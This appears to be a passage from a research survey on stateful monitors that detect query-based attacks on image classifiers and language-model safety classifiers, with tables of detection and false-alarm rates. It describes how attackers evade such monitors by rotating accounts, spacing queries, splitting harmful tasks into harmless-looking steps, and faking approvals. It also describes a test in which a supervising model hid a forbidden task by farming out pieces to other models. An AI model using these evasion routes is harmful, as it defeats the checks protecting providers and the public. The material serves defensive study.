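GWAD also detected SurFree and another attack, QEBA, at every check, although it was trained on neither. In the same comparison, the fingerprint detectors Blacklight and PIHA flagged only 24% and 38% of the Boundary Attack. Li and colleagues had measured 69% for Blacklight, so part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers set up the attack.

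False positive rates depended heavily on the traffic. These figures are percentages of ordinary images that triggered an alarm.

| Ordinary traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed photographs (ImageNet) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Infrared images from aircraft | 16.92 | Can't process grey images | 1.29 |
| Heads in films, low similarity | 2.97 | 4.55 | 0.00 |
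| Heads in films, nearly identical frames | 25.47 | 26.19 | 17.99 |

GWAD did better than the other two on every kind of traffic in the table, but it still flagged almost a fifth of the nearly identical film frames. Footage from a fixed camera in an empty corridor might be just as difficult. If its frames differ only by random noise, the calculation for HopSkipJump applies to them too, so their scores should also form a narrow peak at −0.5.

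The score depends on the order of the queries, so other images between them can break up the pattern. Park and colleagues add a filter that reduces each image to a 128-byte outline and passes the image to GWAD only if it resembles a recent one.

### Trends in the target's probabilities

An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, while the images a camera sends don't depend on those answers. Lee and colleagues use this difference to avoid treating harmless near copies as attacks. Their first phase groups similar queries. It resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80 instead of 50. It is deliberately lenient about what counts as similar, because the second phase can dismiss false alarms.

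Once a group has at least 15 queries, the monitor takes the class that the target gave to the first one and lists the target's probability for that class at every query in the group. The owner can do this even if users see only hard labels. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether each value is related to earlier ones. In its standard form, the statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ²/(n − k),

where n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to a chosen maximum. The test converts Q into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the values were unrelated. The monitor flags the group if p is below 0.025.

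Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.53 in steps of 0.03 over 15 queries. The correlation between neighbouring values is then 0.8. With only k = 1, Q = 15 · 17 · 0.64/14 ≈ 11.7 and p ≈ 0.0006, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the same 15 values came in random order, p would usually be far higher.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. They ran 20 attacks with each of five methods. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of attack queries the monitor flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries it flagged. All figures are averages over the five methods.

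| Detector | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, usual settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

In one passage, Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but the rates would then add up to 1, and they don't, so the usual definitions must apply. Their summary gives 0.06 as the highest false positive rate, but this is an average, and the rate reached 0.09 in the test with the Boundary Attack. The comparison with Blacklight's 0.42 depends on Blacklight's settings. After tuning, Blacklight flagged almost no ordinary queries but missed nearly half of the attack queries on ImageNet.

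The researchers shuffled the camera stills in this test, which removes any trend over time and makes the stills easier to recognize as harmless. A second test is more convincing because it used successive stills. It measured rates per sequence of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each type for each set of images. The two-phase method flagged every attack and none of the ordinary sequences, which included both stills and noisy copies of a single image. Blacklight, with its usual settings, flagged 96% to 100% of the sequences of stills.

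Camera footage can contain trends. If a car drives slowly towards the camera, for example, the target's probability for "car" may rise steadily, and the test can't distinguish this rise from an attacker's progress. Even if the test raises no false alarms in a hundred sequences, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

### How the four signals compare

| Signal | Information needed | Queries before detection | Likely false alarms |
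|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the boundary | The boundary, or the target's two highest probabilities | 38–978 in the decision-tree tests | Customers who send mainly doubtful cases |
| Distances between queries | Inputs and predicted classes, separately for each user | More than 100; 120–5,560 in tests | Series of photographs of one object |
| Changes between queries | Inputs in their original order | About 256, or 16 with slightly lower accuracy | Nearly identical film frames |
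| Trends in probabilities | Inputs and the target's probabilities, in order | 20 on average for CIFAR-10, 45 for ImageNet | Images with the same background; gradual changes in a scene |

Most of these methods require the owner to read and compare inputs, which conflicts with users' privacy. *VOW* (2026) describes a service that checks text for watermarks without seeing the text, so it can't recognise related queries. Counting queries near the boundary needs only the target's probabilities, so an owner could do it without keeping users' images.

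The delays are hard to compare because the detectors have different purposes. An attacker copying the target gains something from almost every answer, so even an early alarm leaves them with a partial copy. Most searches for a single adversarial example need hundreds or thousands of queries, so an attacker detected after 45 may have nothing usable.

The false positive rates also use different units. PRADA's rate of 0.6% means that one block in 167 contained an alarm, or about one such block per 8,300 ordinary queries. The two-phase method's rate of 0.06 means that it flagged one ordinary query in 17. But more than a quarter of the ordinary queries in that test were camera stills, which would make up a far smaller share of the queries to most services.

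## What query monitoring misses

Query monitoring can't detect a zero-query attack, because the target receives only the finished input. A better similarity measure or a longer query history wouldn't help. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that catches query-based attacks after an average of 2.66 queries, but acknowledges that it can't defend against transfer attacks.

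Li and colleagues, who built Blacklight, considered surrogate attacks a small gap in 2020 because these attacks had low success rates and owners could train their models to resist them. The first reason is weaker now because the best image attacks transfer far more often, at least when the attacker can make large changes to the image.

### Training the target to resist transferred attacks

Chen and colleagues propose combining their monitor with ensemble adversarial training. The target model's owner computes adversarial examples on several other models with different designs, then trains the target on those examples. The other models stand in for the surrogates that attackers might use.

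To test this, they trained one image classifier normally and another of the same design with ensemble adversarial training. The attacker's surrogate was a larger network that the owner had not used, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table searches for a good perturbation over many steps.

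| Measure | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Success of one gradient sign step, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Success of Carlini–Wagner, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Success of Carlini–Wagner, one particular label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

If the success rates count every misclassified image, the gradient sign attack added no errors, because the trained model already misclassified 14.6% of clean images.

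The training almost doubles the number of mistakes on clean images. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it reduces the total harm only when more than about 10% of inputs are gradient sign attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the training is worthwhile only if a mistake on an attack harms the owner more than 110 times as much as a mistake on a clean image. That may be realistic for a bank's fraud detector but probably isn't for an app that sorts holiday photos.

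Chen and colleagues' test also used only a normally trained surrogate. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from normally trained surrogates much better than attacks from adversarially trained ones. Those targets had a different kind of adversarial training, so the result may not carry over. Still, an attacker who expects the defence could choose a better surrogate than the one in the test.

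The monitor still detected attacks on the trained model. The Boundary Attack succeeded against the model 95% of the time but triggered an average of 391 detections, and the NES attack succeeded 17% of the time with 442 detections.

### A surrogate fitted to a single image

Chen and colleagues designed a hybrid of the offline attack and the query search to test their own monitor. The attacker trains a small surrogate that imitates the target only for inputs near one image. To get training data, the attacker queries the target with noisy versions of that image, spaced widely enough that the monitor should treat most of them as unrelated. The attacker also adds images very close to the original without querying them, assuming they have the same label. The attacker then computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and tries it on the target.

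This attack used 8,192 queries, compared with about 14,700 for the Boundary Attack. It succeeded 14% of the time and caused 82 detections, about half the maximum of 160 for that many queries. The researchers made the task easier by giving the attacker the best spacing, which a real attacker would have to guess, and by counting any wrong label as a success. A version that aimed for a particular label failed.

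Chen and colleagues see the result as a sign that surrogates could make query-based attacks harder to notice. For now, though, the hybrid seems to serve the attacker worse than the unmodified Boundary Attack. A failed attempt uses as many queries as a successful one, so if it also causes 82 detections, the attacker loses nearly 590 accounts per success, compared with 288 for the Boundary Attack. Against the model with ensemble adversarial training, the hybrid's success rate fell to 5%.

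### False alarms in a busy service

A false positive rate that looks small in an experiment can produce many false alarms in deployment. Li and colleagues expect a model to receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate queries, ten million of them produce 10,000 false alarms a day. If attackers send another 1,000 queries and the monitor flags them all, only one flag in 11 is correct.

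Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include far more attack traffic than a real service would see. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main test, in which 1% of the queries were part of an attack, as a simulation of real-world conditions. The detector found 96% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others, and 98% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, 1,000 attack queries among ten million legitimate ones would produce 960 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, so only 19% of the flags would be correct.

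The harm from false alarms depends on how the owner responds. Rejecting 10,000 queries is a nuisance, but the owner could lose thousands of customers by cancelling the accounts behind them. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the answer the target gave to the earlier, similar image. An attacker then learns nothing new, and an honest user gets an answer that is probably right. That answer could be badly wrong when a small difference matters, such as a person appearing in one corner of a security camera's picture.

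False alarms also limit how far an owner can loosen the definition of a near copy. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight's usual threshold of more than 25 matching hashes missed some attacks that made unusually large changes. It detected only 40% of Boundary Attacks when the limit on the attacker's changes was four times the usual one. Requiring more than 15 matches instead raised this to 95%, but the false positive rate rose from about zero to 0.74%, which is 74,000 false alarms a day in a service with ten million legitimate daily queries. HopSkipJump with the same large limit still escaped 60% of the time.

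### A theoretical limit on detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to describe this trade-off mathematically. They make three assumptions:

- The monitor converts each image x into features H(x) and treats two images as near copies if ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ.
- Distances between features roughly follow distances between images. For some constants K_L and K_U, the distance between two images' features is at least K_L and at most K_U times the distance between the images.
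- The attacker queries an image x and then x + δ, where δ is random noise with standard deviation β in each of the image's d values.

The monitor can detect the second query only if ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L, so the owner would like a high threshold τ. But the monitor also flags every pair of natural images less than τ/K_U apart. Let M be the average distance between two natural images. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs more than τ/K_U apart is at most M·K_U/τ. A false positive rate of α_fp therefore requires

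τ ≤ K_U · M/(1 − α_fp).

Substituting this into the condition for detection gives an upper limit on the detection rate:

α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α_fp).

Because the noise is Gaussian, Hooda and colleagues can write this probability exactly as γ(d/2, R²/(2β²))/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. The limit falls when the attacker spaces queries further apart (larger β) or when natural images lie closer together (smaller M). It rises when the owner accepts more false positives.

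In practice, the limit is very loose. For images with 3,072 values, M = 10, K_U = K_L and a false positive rate of 0.1%, R is 10.01. The length of the noise is nearly always within a few percent of β · √3072, or about 55β. With β = 0.01, that is 0.55, far below R, so the formula allows a detection rate of practically 100%. The limit restricts the monitor only when β reaches about 0.18, which is very heavy noise. Accepting ten times as many false positives raises R only to 10.10. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the trade-off but gives an owner little idea of its size.

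The false positive rate in the formula is also the chance that two natural images match, but an owner cares about the chance that a new image matches anything in the history. If the history holds a million images, each with an independent chance of matching, then keeping false positives to 0.1% of queries requires the chance of a match to be about one in a billion per pair.

In experiments, Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA, the perceptual-hash detector. They measured false positives on up to a million ordinary images from each of two collections, one of small pictures and one of larger photographs, and measured detection by adding noise of different strengths to 100 images. Every increase in detection brought more false positives, and stronger noise made the trade-off worse. On the larger photographs, both detectors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01, far below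 the level at which the formula predicts difficulty. Neither detector strictly meets the second assumption, because a hash can stay the same after a small change and then jump.

Spacing queries more widely makes an attacker harder to detect but slows the attack. The researchers found that noise with a larger β gave a worse estimate of the gradient, so a step in the estimated direction raised the target's loss less.

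### Attacks spread over many accounts

An attacker can evade a per-account monitor by switching accounts before any of them has made enough requests to compare. In the invented log of 14 requests, with k = 3, rotating among five accounts would have avoided all three detections.

Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one person, are common. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) describes a detector that led the social network Renren to ban more than 100,000 of them in about six months. More than 70% of the fake accounts had no links to other fake ones, so Renren could not have found most of them by looking for groups of connected accounts. A company that sells access to a classifier may have even less evidence that accounts are related, since its customers don't usually link their accounts to one another.

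Pooling the query history across accounts, as Blacklight does, solves the problem of attackers who switch accounts. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can switch accounts easily. They mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks into ordinary traffic. Their detector, which also pools queries, found 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same image and 94% when they started from different images.

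The main drawback of pooling is false matches. Suppose two images have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching by accident. If each query is compared only with its user's 1,000 stored images, ten million queries produce about 10 false alarms. If the queries are instead pooled in one history that starts the day empty, each is compared with five million others on average, and false alarms rise to about 50,000. The real number could be higher, because many people photograph the same landmark or share the same joke.

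Searching stored queries can be slow, even when there is enough room to store them. Wang, Chen and colleagues store 512 numbers per image and calculate that 100 queries from each of a million users would take up 190.73 GB, or 95.37 GB at half precision. In their test, one graphics processor compared a new image with a million stored ones in 8.29 milliseconds, or 2.63 at half precision. Search time grows in proportion to the number of images, so searching all hundred million would take 0.83 or 0.26 seconds per query. The researchers describe the search time as manageable for a service of that size, but they base this on the million-image test. They also list faster, approximate search methods, though these may miss some matches.

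Owners can also save space by deleting stored queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups of queries in memory, moves the rest to disk, and deletes everything every 24 hours. The paper acknowledges that this could let long-running attacks escape detection.

Pooling also makes privacy harder to protect. Storing encodings or hashes instead of images helps if someone steals the history, but a pooled monitor's rejections can still reveal what other users have sent. A user whose first upload of a picture gets rejected can infer that someone else has already sent a near copy. Deleting people's queries when they close their accounts would protect them better, but an attacker could then erase evidence by closing an account.

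### Attackers who know about the monitor

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues raised the success rate of adaptive attacks against four stateful defences, including Blacklight, to almost 100%. Teams that built later detectors report much better results against the same kind of attack. The table compares three of these detectors by the success rates of the two attacks that all three teams tested.

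| Detector and attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | New detector, CIFAR-10 | New detector, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet, Boundary Attack | 100% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvQDet, HopSkipJump | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Query Provenance Analysis, Boundary Attack | 98% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Query Provenance Analysis, HopSkipJump | 82% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-phase method, Boundary Attack | 0% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
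| Two-phase method, HopSkipJump | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

AdvQDet compares images using a large pretrained network, which Wang, Chen and colleagues trained further to give similar encodings to altered copies of an image, including copies designed to confuse it. All six adaptive attacks in their test failed. When they tried an attacker who knows the detector's network in full, the detector still flagged the attack within five queries. However, none of their three performance measures is a false positive rate. A network that recognises an image after cropping and recolouring may also match different photographs of the same scene, so these results don't show whether the detector would be usable in a busy service.

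*Query Provenance Analysis* examines groups of queries instead of pairs. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities in each connected group. Forty queries in a chain, each with a similarity of 0.3 to the one before, would pass a detector that flags only pairs above 0.5, but the chain's 39 links would total 39 · 0.3 = 11.7, which would still stand out. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then checks whether their structure looks like an attack.

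Across six adaptive attacks and four sets of images, Li, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on their detector succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The highest rate was 20%, for an attack that sometimes succeeded within ten queries. The detector checks a group of queries only once it contains more than 15, so it can't stop an attack that finishes sooner. It rarely mistook similar-looking ordinary images for an attack, wrongly flagging 0.23% of frames from videos of faces, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight. However, its neural network was trained on examples of the same basic attacks, so it might be worse at recognising a new type.

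The evidence for the two-phase method, which looks for trends in the target's probabilities, is weaker. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang tested only its first phase, which finds similar queries. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but they used only 20 images from each collection, and zero successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their adaptive attacks also all failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where the other two teams measured success rates of 82% to 100%, so their attacks may have been weaker.

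Blacklight also reported a 0% attack success rate before the 2023 evaluation. Most later results come from running the 2023 attack method against detectors whose designers already knew about it. An attack designed for one of the new detectors would be a harder test. AdvQDet's trial with an attacker who knows its network is the closest to such a test.

### Attackers who need no particular input

All these monitors try to stop someone from altering one chosen input. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated images until the target gets one wrong. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so this should take about 13 images. The log would look like an ordinary customer's, because the attacker isn't running a search and the images have nothing in common.

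Ensemble adversarial training makes this attacker's task easier. At an error rate of 14.6%, about seven images should be enough. The same approach can work for a spammer who doesn't care which advertisement gets through. If a filter misses 1% of advertisements, and its mistakes are independent, a spammer who writes 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the inbox.

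## Monitoring requests to language models

Companies that offer language models often screen requests with a safety classifier, which blocks those that ask for help with, for example, a cyberattack. An attacker who can't reproduce this classifier has to send requests and see which ones it blocks, as with a spam filter, so the company can look for related requests in its log.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods designed for images don't carry over directly to language models. An attacker can reword a request completely without changing what it asks for, so the monitor has to compare meanings instead of looking for near copies. Ordinary users also send similar requests. Thousands of students may ask about the same homework problem in one evening, so the monitor has to determine whether a group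 of similar requests is harmful. Because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, the monitor may also have to link seemingly unrelated users.

### A formal definition

Let x₁, x₂, … be the requests in order of arrival, and let 1 mean "reject" and 0 mean "allow". A stateless classifier C decides from the current request alone:

C(x_t) ∈ {0, 1}.

A stateful classifier C_s also uses a stored state S, which summarises what it has received so far. Sabolić and colleagues define it by a decision and an update:

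C_s(x_t, S_{t−1}) ∈ {0, 1}, then S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t).

The initial state S₀ is empty, and the owner chooses what the state contains and the update rule U. The image-based detectors also fit this definition. In Blacklight, S is the shared collection of fingerprints, and U adds the fingerprint of each new image. U can also delete data. For example, the monitor of Chen and colleagues clears an account's history after a detection.

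Under this definition, a stateful classifier can allow a request and later reject an identical one because of other requests it received in between. It can reject a request from a user who has done nothing unusual.

### A record of one user's most suspicious requests

Some attackers divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Improving a stateless classifier helps little against them, because each step may be a request that many honest users also make.

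Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors against this kind of misuse in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker, unrestricted models usually got wrong. An attacker whose own model could answer the questions would have no reason to send them to anyone, just as an attacker with a good surrogate has no need to query the target.

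The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.60 when it judged the steps one at a time. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76.

Their monitor keeps up to 30 requests per user, choosing those with the highest suspicion scores. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones together and labels the user as harmful or benign. If the user is labeled harmful, the monitor denies all their later requests.

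A simpler monitor would read only the user's most recent requests, but an attacker could hide suspicious requests by sending enough harmless ones after them. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, and every twentieth is part of a harmful task. The last 100 requests include only five of these 20. A record of the 30 most suspicious requests could include all 20, provided the scores rank them correctly.

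With this record, the trained Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was apparently better at recognising patterns across many requests. Mixing in harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. The method also assumes that the company can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user.

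### Clusters of requests from many accounts

An attacker can evade per-user records by sending each step from a different account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against thirty organisations. They split the operation into tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic identified the misuse later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

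The researchers designed a monitor to find such connections while an attack is still under way. It groups requests by meaning, whichever account they come from:

1. A language model gives the new request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster if the similarity is high enough, and that cluster's average shifts slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
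4. The monitor stores the request and its score in the cluster and removes duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious in itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request. The monitor allows all other requests without this review.

The similarity in step 3 is a dot product. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the two existing clusters have averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.7. A request at (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so it joins the first cluster. A request at (−0.8, 0.6) has similarities of −0.8 and 0.6, so it starts a new cluster.

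The monitor sends a cluster for review if its k highest suspicion scores add up to more than a threshold and at least k requests score above a minimum. A large cluster therefore doesn't qualify by size alone. Suppose k = 3, the total must exceed 1.2, the minimum score is 0.3, and a single request needs a score of 0.7 to trigger a review by itself. Five accounts send one request each, with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.45. None reaches 0.7, but the three highest add up to 1.35, so the second model reviews the cluster. If a cluster contains 500 homework questions that each score 0.05, the three highest scores add up to only 0.15, so the second model doesn't review it.

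Clusters also keep the search fast. If a million earlier requests form 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. In the tests, the monitor added very little delay for about 99% of requests. The rest took longer, mainly because the second model had to process them.

### Tests of the cluster monitor

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built their own attack. They gave a supervising model a cybersecurity exercise from a public collection, and it passed small steps to more capable models without showing any of them the whole task. The supervisor solved none of the hard exercises alone but 37% to 40% of them with this help. The researchers treated the exercises as forbidden only for the test and don't suggest that models should refuse them.

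They hid the attack conversations among harmless ones with coding agents and web assistants. For comparison, they used a standard monitor that ran on the same language model but judged each conversation alone. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

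| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cluster | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cluster monitor's benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where it caught the same share of attacks with fewer than half as many false positives. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, measured in the attacker's steps, which matters because a refusal after the last step is too late to prevent the attack.

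A false positive rate of 4.30% is still high for a public service. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the cluster monitor caught roughly ten percentage points more attacks at similar false positive rates in both settings. However, real traffic could be far more lopsided than 100 to 1.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked and could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. The attacks exposed two main weaknesses. Differences in wording could split related requests between nearby clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous old requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consider several nearby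 clusters at once and to show the second model only the most suspicious requests, without duplicates.

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly helped to detect ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards, because people reused variants of the same text in different sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off, even as the conversation grew. The monitor also caught 82% of the sessions in which someone tried to mislead the second model with faked approvals. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

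### Blocking a whole cluster

Sabolić and colleagues built a simpler version of the cluster monitor for their study. It sends a cluster to the second model once it contains five requests, regardless of how suspicious they are. If the model classifies the cluster as harmful, the monitor refuses every later request that falls into it. One misclassification can therefore affect everyone who asks about the same subject, whereas the original monitor decides on each request separately.

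The researchers measured how often their monitor blocked harmless requests, using prompts from public collections of real conversations. It blocked 3.5% of them, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier alone. These rates are per request, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates per conversation in the table above. The researchers suggest that better instructions for the second model might lower the monitor's rate, but they did not test this.

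Despite the false alarms, companies have a good reason to combine evidence across requests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack on two companies' safety classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries and drew many flags. It therefore recommended monitoring patterns across traffic. Sabolić and colleagues found that cluster monitoring stopped existing automated attacks in their original form but not versions adapted to it.

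### Anthropic's account networks

Anthropic has also had to link accounts on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

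That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer. Many of the requests also looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Repetition exposed the campaigns, as variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The traffic was concentrated on a few abilities valuable for training, such as programming and using software tools.

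Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. For Moonshot, Anthropic says the request data matched public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

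Much of the access came through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell its services in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers for distillation traffic and tools for finding coordinated accounts, and began sharing technical evidence with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had used most often to open accounts. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. Anthropic published no error rates for its detection tools, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate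 customers the tools flag.

The stated aim of these campaigns was to copy Claude's capabilities, not to get a forbidden request past a classifier. They most resemble an attack that trains a surrogate on the target's answers, except that the copy is the goal rather than a tool for computing an attack. A monitor that looks for harmful requests could easily miss such a campaign. In the cluster monitor of Brown and colleagues, 10,000 data-analysis prompts with low suspicion scores would never reach the second model. Volume, repetition and links between accounts are better evidence. Even when a campaign is detected, the attacker keeps the answers already collected. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but by Anthropic's count it was the largest of the three.

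The competitor that made the accusations used the same announcement to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. None of the three companies had replied publicly or to journalists when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the story. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected a separate US accusation that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, released in July. It also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

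In September, three US government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no single provider or route would reveal the whole campaign. If so, even a monitor that covers every account at one provider would capture only part of the evidence, which makes it more important for providers to share technical data.

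Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the total it reported in February for the other three companies together. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. If all of them were active at the peak, each averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day, more than the average account in the February case made in total.
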